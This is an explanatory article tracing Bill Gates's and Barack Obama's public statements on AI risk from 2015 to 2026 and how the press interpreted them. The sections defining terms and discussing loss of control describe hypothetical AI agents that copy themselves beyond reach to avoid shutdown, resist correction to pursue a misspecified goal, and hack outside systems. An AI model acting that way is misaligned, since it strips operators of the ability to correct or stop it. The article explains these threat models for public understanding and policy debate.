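# What Bill Gates and Barack Obama have said about AI risk, and how commentators read them

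## Who are Gates and Obama in this debate, and what prompted their 2026 statements?

Bill Gates, who co-founded the software company Microsoft, and Barack Obama, president of the United States from 2009 to 2017, both issued public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) in the second half of 2026. Gates began with a long essay on 26 August, and in December he sent the incoming Congress a list of the laws he wants. Obama talked about AI at a fundraiser on 10 September and posted a short statement on the social network X four days later. They spoke separately, but both think governments should not leave the technology to the companies that build it.

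### Why people listen to them, and why some do not

Gates has run a software company and funded work in biology. Gates (2026), in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, the August essay, wrote that he has had only two jobs, the first at Microsoft. Since he stopped running the company, he has worked mostly through the Gates Foundation, a charity that concentrates on global health, including epidemics, and that by his count gave away more than $100 billion in its first 25 years. In a 2015 talk, five years before COVID-19, he warned that the world was not ready for the next epidemic. His warning that AI could help someone make a biological weapon therefore follows a long involvement with related risks, though as a funder and not as a virologist. He also has access to the heads of AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, described how Gates conferred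 at length with researchers, safety advocates and company heads, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the "frontier labs" that train the most capable AI models. Gates told one of the people he consulted that he could "reach CEOs on this better than you can".

Those conversations are also a weakness, because Gates does not train AI models and presumably learns much of what he knows about the newest ones from the people who do. *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) reports that in December he endorsed proposals by Amodei and by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, another frontier lab, and said that he agreed with both essays. When Gates and the lab heads agree, then, their views are closer to one opinion than to two independent ones. Gates also had dealings with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, and on 10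 June 2026 he went to the Capitol for a closed-door interview with the House committee investigating Epstein. A photograph of his arrival accompanies South Carolina Public Radio's *Bill Gates' big warning on AI* (2026). Gates calls the association "a huge mistake" and has said he knows that some people may dismiss his warnings because of it. People who have talked with him told Olson that his campaign was a "comeback tour" for a damaged reputation. This history is a fair reason to ask about his motives, but it is not evidence about whether an AI model can help make a virus.

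Obama's importance in this debate is political. Late in 2016, in the last months of his presidency, the White House published the US government's first major reports on AI, one of them largely about automation and jobs, so he dealt with the subject before most politicians had noticed it. But he trained as a lawyer and can't vouch for claims about what a given model can do. His influence is within the Democratic Party, whose leader in the House of Representatives, Hakeem Jeffries, was with him at the fundraiser, and Republicans have little reason to take guidance from someone raising money for their opponents. There is also a smaller question about conflicts of interest. Gil (2026), in *Barack Obama*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo, noted that Obama drew attention to Project Blueprint, an effort to bring AI leaders and Democratic lawmakers together on policy. Obama's former press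 secretary Jay Carney leads the project. The venture capital firm SV Angel announced it, and as an investor in technology companies, the firm has a stake in how they are regulated.

### Five terms

Both men spoke of several dangers in one breath, and it helps to have separate names for them.

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A program that could beat the best chemists at chemistry, the best barristers at argument and the best generals at planning would qualify, but one that only plays chess better than anyone would not. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, Gates predicted that AI will soon outdo people at most tasks by a wide margin, and that "there is no limit to how much better it can become." He does not use the word "superintelligence" in that passage, and "most tasks" is a lower bar than "nearly all", but he is describing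 progress toward it.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. For example, a company might order an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) to shut down and find that it has copied itself to machines the company cannot reach. Misuse is harm that people do by deliberately using AI for it, as when a gang uses AI to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The AI in the hospital case does exactly what its users ask, so making AI more obedient would help against loss of control but not against misuse.

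Labour displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to machines, can happen even when the technology works properly and nobody intends harm. An insurer that replaces its call centre with an AI system displaces the people who answered the phones, even if every customer prefers the new service.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A man-made virus that killed everyone is a clear example. The "a billion deaths" figure that made headlines for Gates in September would exceed the toll of any war or epidemic on record, but it does not meet this definition, since more than seven billion people would still be alive. The term describes how bad an outcome is, whatever causes it. Misuse and loss of control could each, in principle, end in extinction.

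### The statements, August to December 2026

- 26 August: Gates published his essay and gave interviews to Axios and the New York Times. Dealing with AI's risks should be "the world's top priority", he told the Times, whose article The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted.
- 10 September: Obama said at a private fundraiser with Jeffries that AI could be "dangerous" if nobody got on top of it. Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026) placed the event in Manhattan.
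- 14 September: Obama wrote on X that he was neither an "accelerationist", someone who wants AI as fast as possible and expects great benefits, nor a "doomer", someone who thinks it will probably destroy humanity.
- About 21 September: Gates announced a coalition for global access to AI and said that most of society was unaware of the technology's speed, according to CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot*.
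- 27 September: Gates appeared on the television programme *Meet the Press*. Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, had previewed the interview two days earlier.
- 29 September: on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast, Gates said that AI had crossed danger thresholds in biology and cyberattack early in the year, as Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*, reported.
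- 11 October: Gates ranked AI as more dangerous than cars, planes and drugs and wanted a meeting with President Donald Trump, according to TMZ's *Bill Gates Warns A.I. Is Most Dangerous Technology Ever, Wants Trump Meeting* (2026).
- 3 December: at an Axios conference in San Francisco Gates predicted a newsworthy cyberattack every week for years. Bragg (2026), in *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*, also has him rejecting the idea of an "off switch".
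- 4 December: Gates published his open letter to Congress, with seven steps for its first 100 days. "Many jobs will disappear, some permanently," he wrote, in a line that Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, quoted.

Gates published the letter on Friday 4 December, although The News International's *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (2026) dates it to Thursday 3 December. Fried reported that he published it on Friday, in a story that went online at 12:01 a.m. Pacific time that day. Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, also gives Friday, the day after the San Francisco conference.

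Obama's fundraiser was closed to the public, and his quoted words come from a transcript his office released. Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) describes the transcript as partial. The quotations are therefore dependable, but his staff chose which passages the public would read.

### What was happening around them

Gates's essay came before the September alarm and had separate causes. People who know his thinking told Olson that he was dismayed by the models' growing power, a run of alarming security incidents and what he saw as weak regulation. In *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (Fried, 2026), the Axios interview published with the essay, he said that, robots aside, "the bad stuff is imminent", and that he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the present course. His language grew stronger over the next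 month, and by 30 September *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) was quoting his description of AI as "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near".

Meanwhile, the fear had spread well beyond Gates. In the week of 7 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher formerly of OpenAI, resigned and accused AI companies on X of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that the people building the technology sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt." According to Gil, many other researchers inside and outside the labs then voiced the same fear. Reuters traced the talk of extinction to resignations like Coxon's and to cases in which AI agents had hacked outside systems. Coxon was well placed to know what colleagues think, and someone who gives up a job to say such a thing is probably not advertising the product. But the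 post is testimony about what those colleagues believe, and they could be sincere and still be wrong.

Obama spoke at the fundraiser that Thursday. He said AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and urged Jeffries to "put together a framework for a very public conversation" if the Democrats win the House and make him speaker. The passages Reuters quoted do not mention Coxon, so only the timing suggests that the resignation prompted these remarks.

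In his post on X, by contrast, Obama named the event he was responding to. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei had called on AI companies to slow their work on more capable models so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, publicly agreed. On Monday 14 September, Obama welcomed the labs' agreement as "a good and necessary first step". It was easy for the companies to agree, because each gains if its rivals also slow down, and Reuters reported only support for the idea, with no date and no limit on anyone's training. Obama did not rely much on the agreement either, and went on to ask Washington for "concrete proposals, laws and regulations" on safety, jobs and children, and for AI's benefits to be spread widely.

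The timing mattered too, because the midterm elections of 3 November, which would decide control of the House, were less than eight weeks away. Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), an Associated Press story, described Americans of both parties already complaining about what data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, do to farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. Some of what Obama said at the fundraiser was campaign advice. "I would talk about this," he said, and he sketched the plan he would offer, which included safety, protecting children, and careful thought about where job losses would fall. According to Reuters, he also wanted the 2028 presidential candidates to put AI near the centre of their programmes.

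Other Democrats were taking similar positions. Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, called for government safeguards in a television appearance on 13 September, and Kamala Harris, the former vice president, asked Congress for new laws and a federal oversight body the next day. Trump was dismissing the warnings, which gave Democrats a difference they could campaign on. Obama's concern may be sincere, and he had talked about automation while in office, but the election helps to explain why he raised it that week and to that audience.

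Gates took more care to stay out of the election. In August he had told Fried, "I'd say neither party is very knowledgeable or being thoughtful about this." In October, Olson's sources said that he was personally pressing business leaders and considering committing major resources of his own. His letter appeared a month after the election, addressed to the members of both parties who would sit in the new Congress from January.

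Others were asking for more than Gates was. Fried reported that, in the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders urged the country to treat AI as a national emergency, and Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, demanded an immediate pause on advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks. Gates's seven steps do not include a pause. He had written in August that he would "likely support" a credible plan for slowing AI worldwide, but that he did not expect to see one.

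## What had they said about AI before August 2026, and did their views change?

Gates once argued against the kind of slowdown that he said in August 2026 he would probably support. In July 2023 he wrote that the world should not hold back new AI even for a while, because cybercriminals would carry on regardless. Osmonbekov began an account of Gates's change of mind with an essay from that month, and wrote that Gates "once heralded the age of AI as an optimist". Fried called him "long one of technology's leading optimists". Gates's confidence did fall sharply between 2023 and 2026, but he had already said publicly in 2015 that superintelligence worried him, and reporters counted him among the targets when a think tank mocked AI "alarmists" that winter. Obama's view of the timing changed at least as much. In 2016 he thought superhuman machines, if they ever came, would be a problem for his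 children or grandchildren.

### Gates among the worried, 2015 and 2016

During a question session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, a user asked Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he replied, as quoted in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well", and that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with Elon Musk on this and did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

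In his answer, which is only a few sentences long, Gates doesn't estimate a probability or explain how the harm would come about. He was more specific about the near future. In remarks quoted by Design News (2015), he predicted that within ten years computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation, and engineers would have solved "mechanical robot tasks like picking fruit or moving a hospital patient". He was right about vision, speech and translation but too optimistic about robots.

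Reporters at the time noticed Gates's concern but did not find it extreme. The physicist Stephen Hawking had said a few weeks earlier that advanced AI could end the human race, and TechRadar's *Scared of robots* judged Gates "somewhat more measured". The Week's *Bill Gates* contrasted him with Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft's research arm, who had said days before that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks. Gates expressed the concern again in another Reddit session a year later, and the headline of Hutt (2016), *Bill Gates on Reddit*, reported his agreement with Musk and Hawking.

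The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation, gave an annual mock "Luddite Award" for what it considered the year's worst anti-technology idea. The name refers to the English workers who smashed looms in the nineteenth century. On 21 December 2015, ITIF announced ten nominees and listed first the "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse.

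Sources differ on whether ITIF named Gates among the AI "alarmists" it nominated for its 2015 Luddite Award. The announcement by ITIF (2015) mentions only Musk and Hawking as examples. The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015), published the same day, has almost the same sentence with Gates's name added, and Silicon UK reported that ITIF had called all three men alarmist. Gates's name may come from a longer report that ITIF put out on the nominees. The alarmists won in January 2016 with 27 percent of a public vote. The announcement of the result by ITIF (2016) gave the award to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" and again named only Musk and Hawking, although IBTimes UK wrote that Gates was part of the group because he had agreed with Musk. ITIF probably had Gates in mind too, but it would be wrong to say that he won the award.

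Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, complained that doomsday talk would frighten the public and politicians and so reduce support for AI research, though he did not think Musk or Hawking was personally a Luddite. His prediction proved wrong; by July 2023 Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023).

Many AI researchers shared ITIF's irritation, though. In 2016 the White House asked the public for comments on AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, collected some of the replies in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Sven Koenig, replying for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, complained that the media ran "the opinions of celebrity non-experts". Stephen Smith, replying for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that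 most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and blamed "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines" for reinforcing the idea. Neither named Gates in these passages, but he fits the description fairly well. So in 2015 and 2016 he was more worried than much of the field.

### Gates in 2023: concerned, and confident

In mid-2022 Gates challenged OpenAI to train an AI to pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, which American teenagers take for university credit. He thought it would take two or three years, but OpenAI took a few months. In September he watched its model get 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right, and an outside expert gave its exam the top mark.

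Gates told this story in *The Age of AI has Begun*, a March 2023 essay mostly about what AI could do for health, schools and poor countries. Prakash (2023) described him as "famously optimistic" about the technology in *Bill Gates says the ‘age of A.I. has begun’*. In a short passage on risk, Gates named "the threat posed by humans armed with AI", meaning misuse, and asked governments to work with companies to limit it. He then asked whether a machine might decide that people were a threat, or stop caring about them. "Possibly," he answered, "but this problem is no more urgent today" than before the recent advances. He was sure that superintelligence would come, but said it could be "a decade away or a century away".

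He was calm because AI still could not set its own goals or control the physical world, so he thought nothing in the past few months had brought "strong AI" substantially closer. This is hard to reconcile with the exam story, in which a machine did in months what he had expected to take years. That might seem to call for a shorter estimate. His range of ten to a hundred years is close to an admission that he did not know when strong AI would arrive.

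Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023 by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *Statement on AI Risk* lists him as "Bill Gates, Gates Ventures", after his private office. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its staff checked each signature by email or in person, so a mix-up is unlikely. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also signed, as did Horvitz, who eight years earlier had seen no great risk. The statement gives no date or probability, so one could sign it and still believe, as Gates had written in March, that the danger was no nearer than before.

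In July, Gates published *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, the essay that people now quote as the high point of his optimism. He gave three reasons for confidence. First, people had managed the risks of new technology before. Nobody banned cars after the first crash, and governments brought in speed limits, safety standards and licences. Second, he expected AI to help with the problems it caused, since a program that finds software flaws is as useful to the people who fix them as to hackers. Third, he thought countries could adapt old laws and pass new ones, as they had done with internet fraud. To address the risk of a cyberweapons arms race, he pointed to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he credited with preventing all-out nuclear war, and suggested that governments consider a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

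The precedent of cars is the weak point in Gates's argument. Societies came to manage cars because each crash killed only a few people and everyone else could learn from it. An engineered epidemic might not leave that much time. Gates mentioned bioterrorism only briefly in the essay, as one reason a pause would be a mistake. He argued that people who wanted to use AI for such attacks would not stop either, but he did not explain how a country would defend itself against one.

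Gates wrote that he would not deal with an AI "that can learn any subject or task", and he raised but did not answer the question of whether anyone should build a "super AI". Fortune was therefore wrong to report that he was "dismissing fears the technology could destroy humanity". TIME read him more carefully, and pointed out both the omission and his recent signature on the extinction statement. It added that Gates still owned a stake in Microsoft, one of OpenAI's biggest investors, and so had "a lot riding on the future of AI". This gave him a financial reason to sound reassuring in 2023, which counts against treating that year's essays as his natural view and his later warnings as a departure from it.

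### The year and a half before the August essay

In February 2025 Gates told Jimmy Fallon on *The Tonight Show* that within a decade AI would make good medical advice and tutoring free and commonplace. When Fallon asked whether the world would still need humans, Gates replied, "Not for most things," but added that people would keep some activities for themselves and would not want to watch computers play baseball. He was talking more about abundance than danger, but his answer went much further than his position in March 2023, when he listed teaching and caring for patients among the things software would never do.

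Gates published his annual letter on 9 January 2026. "Of all the things humans have ever created, AI will change society the most," he wrote (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*). He named two dangers, misuse and disruption of the job market. On misuse, he cited his 2015 talk about epidemics and said the world now faced something worse than a natural pandemic, the risk that a non-government group would use "open source AI tools to design a bioterrorism weapon". He wanted politicians to spend 2026 preparing for the effect on jobs.

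Gates's letter was still hopeful. GeekWire quoted his belief that the next decade would bring "a new era of unprecedented progress" and reported that bioterrorism was his top concern about AI. He had therefore already made the August essay's central claim about misuse seven months earlier.

### Did an optimist become an alarmist?

By August 2026, Gates had mostly stopped presenting AI in hopeful terms. Mediaite's *‘This is Insane!’ Bill Gates Shouts a Five-Alarm Warning* quoted him as "deafened by the silence" of others about the risks. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development* includes an extract from a CNN report in which he warns that the models might turn against human interests. His words on four subjects follow, taken from the 2015 Reddit answer, the two 2023 essays, and the statements of August and September 2026.

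| Subject | January 2015 | March and July 2023 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence and loss of control | A concern "a few decades after" machines take on many jobs | "A decade away or a century away"; loss of control "no more urgent" than before | AI "could begin to act against our interests and we could lose control", in Slashdot |
| Misuse | Not in his answer | "The threat posed by humans armed with AI" | AI could "drive events that cause a billion deaths", in Osmonbekov |
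| Jobs | "Should be positive if we manage it well" | "A bumpy transition" | "Many jobs will disappear forever", in Mediaite |
| Whether society will cope | Puzzled that "some people are not concerned" | "We have done it before" | "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era", in Mediaite |

Gates's view of timing changed most on misuse. In 2023 he described AI-assisted bioterrorism as something bad people would like to attempt. In September 2026 he told Ezra Klein that AI's ability to help a terrorist kill hundreds of millions "exists today". He has also shortened his estimate for superintelligence, but by less than the quotations suggest. His 2023 range ran from ten years to a century, so it already allowed for 2033, and he has since dropped the upper end. He still ranks the two dangers as he did in 2023. According to Osmonbekov, he thinks the "imminent risk" from people with bad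 intentions outweighs the longer-term risk of AI escaping human control.

The usual story misleads most about severity, because the worst outcome Gates was willing to consider did not grow. "A billion deaths" sounds far worse than anything in the 2023 essays, but in May 2023 he had signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction, which is worse still. He did come to think that a bad outcome was much more likely, as his overall verdicts show. In July 2023 he saw "more reasons than not to be optimistic" about managing the risks. In August 2026 he told Fried that there was a very high chance of AI doing more harm than good on the present course.

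Gates's opinion of institutions fell the most. In 2023 he cited cars as proof that societies learn to live with dangerous machines, but by October 2026 he was comparing AI with cars to show how much more dangerous AI is. He had also cited the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a success to copy. In September 2026 he complained that governments lacked the technical expertise about AI that they had once built up about nuclear weapons, because AI came out of private companies. In August he told the New York Times that he was dumbfounded by voluntary measures, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and that he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of AI systems capable of designing the molecules for a pandemic.

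A smaller change concerns care work. In 2023 Gates predicted that the demand for people who teach, nurse and look after the elderly would "never go away". In August 2026 he proposed that society should forbid replacing people with AI in some of these jobs, including caregiving, and called the idea "Human Reserved". This suggests he no longer expected demand alone to protect those jobs. His worries about children also grew. In July 2023 he wrote about pupils who let AI write their essays, and compared this with the arrival of pocket calculators. Three years later, in a passage that Fortune (2026) quoted, he feared that AI companions would be "highly addictive" and that children would miss what they learn from dealing with other people. He doubted that he would have worked as hard at making friends if he had had an AI companion as a boy.

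Some of Gates's views stayed the same. He has always expected large benefits in medicine, and since at least 2023 he has worried about who will get them. That year he wrote that market forces would not naturally produce AI for the poorest. In August 2026 he expressed the same concern more strongly, writing that AI would be "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". He already wanted new laws in 2023, and he had proposed a tax on robots in 2017.

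Gates's change of view looks less like a conversion in light of his full July 2023 essay. He wrote that people could manage the risks, "but we need to move fast", and that governments had to build the expertise to make good laws. He limited the argument to AI built for particular purposes. By his own account in August 2026, governments had not moved fast and the models had become far more capable. Given his 2023 view, both developments were reasons to become more worried.

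This does not excuse everything in Gates's 2023 essay, in which he wrote flatly that nobody should try to hold back AI for a time. His reason was that bad actors would not stop. He still believes that, and it is presumably why he now asks for a worldwide plan and doubts that he will see one. But he could have asked for a worldwide plan in 2023 too, and he did not.

The story of a change in Gates's views is accurate from 2023 onwards, as a description of his tone and his faith in governments. It isn't accurate for the whole decade, because he was worried about AI at the start. He also sounded calmest in the year he signed a warning about extinction.

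### Obama in 2016

Obama set out his early views on AI in the technology magazine WIRED, whose November 2016 issue he guest-edited. He chose to talk with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT News, they met at the White House, Scott Dadich, the magazine's editor, moderated, and WIRED put the interview online on 12 October.

Obama distinguished between two kinds of AI. Specialised AI does one sort of task, such as steering a car or ranking search results, and he said it had been "seeping into our lives" without people noticing (quoted in Futurism's *Obama*). General AI would match people across the whole range of thinking, and he said it was still "a reasonably long way away" (quoted by MIRI). The press did not always report this accurately. The summary at the top of Madanapalle (2016), *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships*, says that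 "we might have general AI soon", which is close to the opposite of what Obama thought.

Obama thought even specialised AI could be dangerous. He imagined an algorithm whose only job was to get hold of the nuclear codes and work out how to launch missiles. If it taught itself and was good at that one task, it would be a serious problem even without general intelligence. He had therefore told his national security team to worry less for now about machines taking over, and more about hostile states and groups using such tools to break into systems. He thus ranked misuse above loss of control, ten years before Gates did the same on television.

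Obama was relaxed about superintelligence. Ito thought that general AI would need a series of further breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord, ready to pull it out. In a passage that MIRI reproduced, he made the same point seriously, saying it was prudent to think about "benchmarks" that would show general intelligence on the horizon. If it came over three decades or five, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and "figure it out". Both remarks rest on the assumptions that people would have a long warning and could still switch the machine off when the warning came.

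Obama was more uneasy about AI's effect on the economy. He said AI could bring "enormous prosperity and opportunity", but "it could increase inequality. It could suppress wages" (quoted in ETCentric: *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*). The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* covered the subject in December 2016.

The administration's general report on AI, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), has the same date as the interview. Two of Obama's officials, the science adviser John Holdren and the chief technology officer Megan Smith, signed the covering letter, and they thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match human intelligence broadly within 20 years. The report's committee concluded that worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact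 on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and pay for research on longer-term ones.

That argument is reasonable if there is plenty of time, but the committee had some evidence that there might not be. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. That does not strictly contradict "very unlikely" by 2036, but the two are hard to reconcile. The committee answered that such predictions were highly uncertain, which is as much a reason to doubt confident reassurance as to doubt alarm.

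Most of the coverage took the report as reassurance. Mlot's *White House* (2016) had a headline telling readers not to "worry about killer robots", and Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) stressed that the administration was not pushing for broad regulation. People who already worried about superintelligence were divided. MIRI found the result "very promising", since the government had at least acknowledged the problem and recommended research on it. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had published a book about superintelligent machines in 2002, thought in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that underestimating AI's impact had led to weak recommendations on openness. Ten years on, Hibbard's criticism looks better than MIRI's optimism.

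Officials wrote the report, so not every sentence is necessarily Obama's own view. But on the main point, he said much the same to WIRED in his own words.

### From fake videos to "catastrophe"

After he left office, Obama talked about AI mainly as a source of lies. He was still concerned about misuse, but by propagandists instead of hackers. In a speech on disinformation at Stanford University in April 2022, he described seeing a fake video of himself saying things he never said, and warned of what such fakes could do to elections and courts if nobody set standards. In June 2023 he told his former strategist David Axelrod, on the podcast *The Axe Files*, that he was probably the most filmed and recorded person in history, which gave forgers plenty of material. He hoped for digital marks that would let people tell real recordings from fakes.

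By 2025, jobs had become Obama's main concern about AI. At Hamilton College in New York State that April, he said that AI could already write code better than most programmers and that much routine programming work would disappear. The next month, he shared Amodei's warning about office jobs with his followers on X.

In September 2026 Obama added the largest dangers to the list. Gil summarised the post on X as saying that AI might lead to breakthroughs in medicine, energy and education, or to economic disruption, greater inequality and catastrophe, depending on choices people are making now. The biggest change from 2016 is the timing. Obama then left general AI to a later generation, and his administration thought it should hardly affect policy, but by 2026 he wanted laws.

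He still places himself between two camps. In 2016 he took superintelligence seriously enough to want benchmarks but doubted that it was close, and in 2026 he identified as neither an accelerationist nor a doomer. He has been concerned about inequality and the loss of work throughout.

Obama did not say in the September post why his timetable had shortened, but readers can use milestones from the 2016 report to judge whether he was right to shorten it. The committee had asked researchers what would show that general AI was getting closer, and they gave three kinds of answer. The first was a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. The second was a single method that could do work which had needed several. The third was progress on technical problems such as transfer learning, which means using what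 a system has learned in one area to do well in another. No robot cleans a house that well yet, but a single language model now writes software, translates and answers medical questions, so the field has gone a long way towards the other two. Obama had said that people should watch for signs like these and act when they saw them.

Obama's call for regulation also fits what he told WIRED in 2016. He said that while a technology is young, government should have a light touch, let "a thousand flowers" bloom and pay for research, but that it would have to get more involved as the technology matured. Asking for laws in 2026 is consistent with that principle if he thought AI had matured, though someone who thinks AI is still young could cite the same interview against him.

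## What do they say about superintelligence and loss of control?

Gates expects AI to become much better than people at most tasks, and he thinks people could lose control of it. He still ranks that danger second, behind the harm people can do with existing AI. Obama has said less on the subject. He thinks a catastrophe is possible and that good decisions can prevent it, but his remarks are consistent with almost any estimate of how likely it is.

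### How far Gates thinks AI will go

In his December letter to Congress, Gates called the analogy between AI and personal computers or the internet "totally misleading". He rejected the idea that AI will change society in a way that is "transformative, but neither radical nor rapid". He wrote that AI "is the first technology that can think like a human", and that new models make fewer mistakes as researchers get better at having them check their own work and "improve themselves". He concluded that AI will soon be "substantially better than people at most tasks", with no limit to further improvement.

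Gates put no date on "soon". "No limit" is an exaggeration if he meant it literally, since nobody can play noughts and crosses better than perfectly, and no amount of intelligence will forecast the weather on a given afternoon ten years from now. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that progress won't stop at the human level. Windows Central, in an article that quotes his January letter, reported that he did not expect AI to plateau before it surpassed human intelligence. Chess offers some support for this. A program beat the world champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving for decades, which showed that the best human players had been far from the limit. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most jobs do not, so progress elsewhere may be slower.

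Part of Gates's confidence comes from private conversations. In an interview that TechSpot quoted, he said that people who understand "how much better it's getting" are "very worried" in private. He thought executives played this down in public because of the money flowing into AI companies. He told Fried, "I don't really know anybody who's not concerned." Nobody outside those conversations can check this, and people who are worried about AI are probably more eager to talk to Gates about it than people who aren't.

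The usual argument for loss of control is that an AI becomes dangerous when it combines superior ability with the wrong goal. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, has plenty of computing power and meets no interference. If its operators give it a goal slightly different from the one they meant, it has a reason to avoid correction, because correction would keep it from reaching that goal. People can catch an agent that is less capable than they are, but they may not catch one that plans better than they do and knows more about computer security. The argument assumes that AI systems pursue goals consistently over long periods, and sceptics doubt that language models do.

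Gates accepts the conclusion and gave the same warning in his August essay. He also told Fried that the risks involving cybersecurity, biology, human relationships and AI control were "all like flashing either yellow or red", but did not specify which colour applied to each.

Gates seems less convinced that AI could kill everyone. In the excerpts Scribner quoted from the *Meet the Press* interview, Gates said that AI could cause a billion deaths, "even though it's pretty hard to get to 100%". He was talking about misuse by "people with ill intent using the latest AI tools", and he mentioned extinction to say that it would be difficult. The excerpts don't support Scribner's introductory claim that Gates could see a future in which AI "wipes out humanity". "Pretty hard" does leave extinction possible, though, which fits with his having signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

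### What he said about kill switches

By late September, some American policymakers wanted a compulsory "kill switch" that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026). On *Meet the Press*, Gates called the kill switch "kind of a weird thing" and said, "It's not enough to have a kill switch," according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026). Of AI models, he said, "We're not yet at the point where they autonomously grab computers" and can't be shut down, and he thought the public discussion showed "how nontechnical various people are". He did not oppose a switch, but he also wanted companies to monitor their advanced models and keep records of "exactly what's being done" with them.

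Osmonbekov gave a slightly garbled account of this in Fortune. She wrote that Gates thinks a kill switch is insufficient because AI cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down. She then quoted him giving a different reason, that somebody has to keep track of how people use the models, because "the kill switches alone would not prevent these tragedies". Slashdot's quotations confirm that Gates said both things, but her "because" makes little sense, since a switch should work better on an AI that can't resist it.

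He probably reasoned that a kill switch is meant for an AI that has run out of control, which he thinks hasn't happened yet, and that the danger today is a terrorist or criminal who asks a working model for help. On this reasoning, a switch could cut that person off only after somebody noticed the misuse, and the company needs records to notice it. The switch would also be useless against an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, once copies were on thousands of private machines.

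This argument strongly supports keeping records, but it is a poor reason to dismiss switches. If AI may one day be able to resist shutdown, the time to build and test a reliable way of shutting it down is before that day. Gates had no objection to a switch in September, so he may have disagreed with its supporters only about emphasis, though by December he was rejecting the idea of an "off switch". The records he wants would help with both dangers, because logs can record both a customer asking about viruses and an agent doing something that no customer asked for.

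### What Obama's post rules out

In his post of 14 September, Obama called AI's likely effects "not overhyped" and said he had been watching the field for over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Obama backs AI slowdown as Trump rejects tighter guardrails* (2026). Gil quotes him as saying he was neither "an AI accelerationist who believes it will lead to some techno-utopia" nor "a doomer who thinks it will inevitably lead to humanity's destruction". Obama said that whether AI led to breakthroughs or catastrophe would depend on choices people were making now.

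Obama's word "inevitably" limits his definition of a doomer to someone who is certain of destruction, though the term usually means someone who thinks it probable. Hardly anyone is certain. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September alarm, wrote of colleagues who believed that AI "could" kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on getting AI to do what its makers intend), put the chance of such an event at more than 10 percent within the next decade, Reuters reported. Someone who holds that estimate can still think survival much more likely, so Hubinger is not a doomer by Obama's definition. Obama therefore distanced himself from a view that few people hold, and he could still agree with most of those who are afraid.

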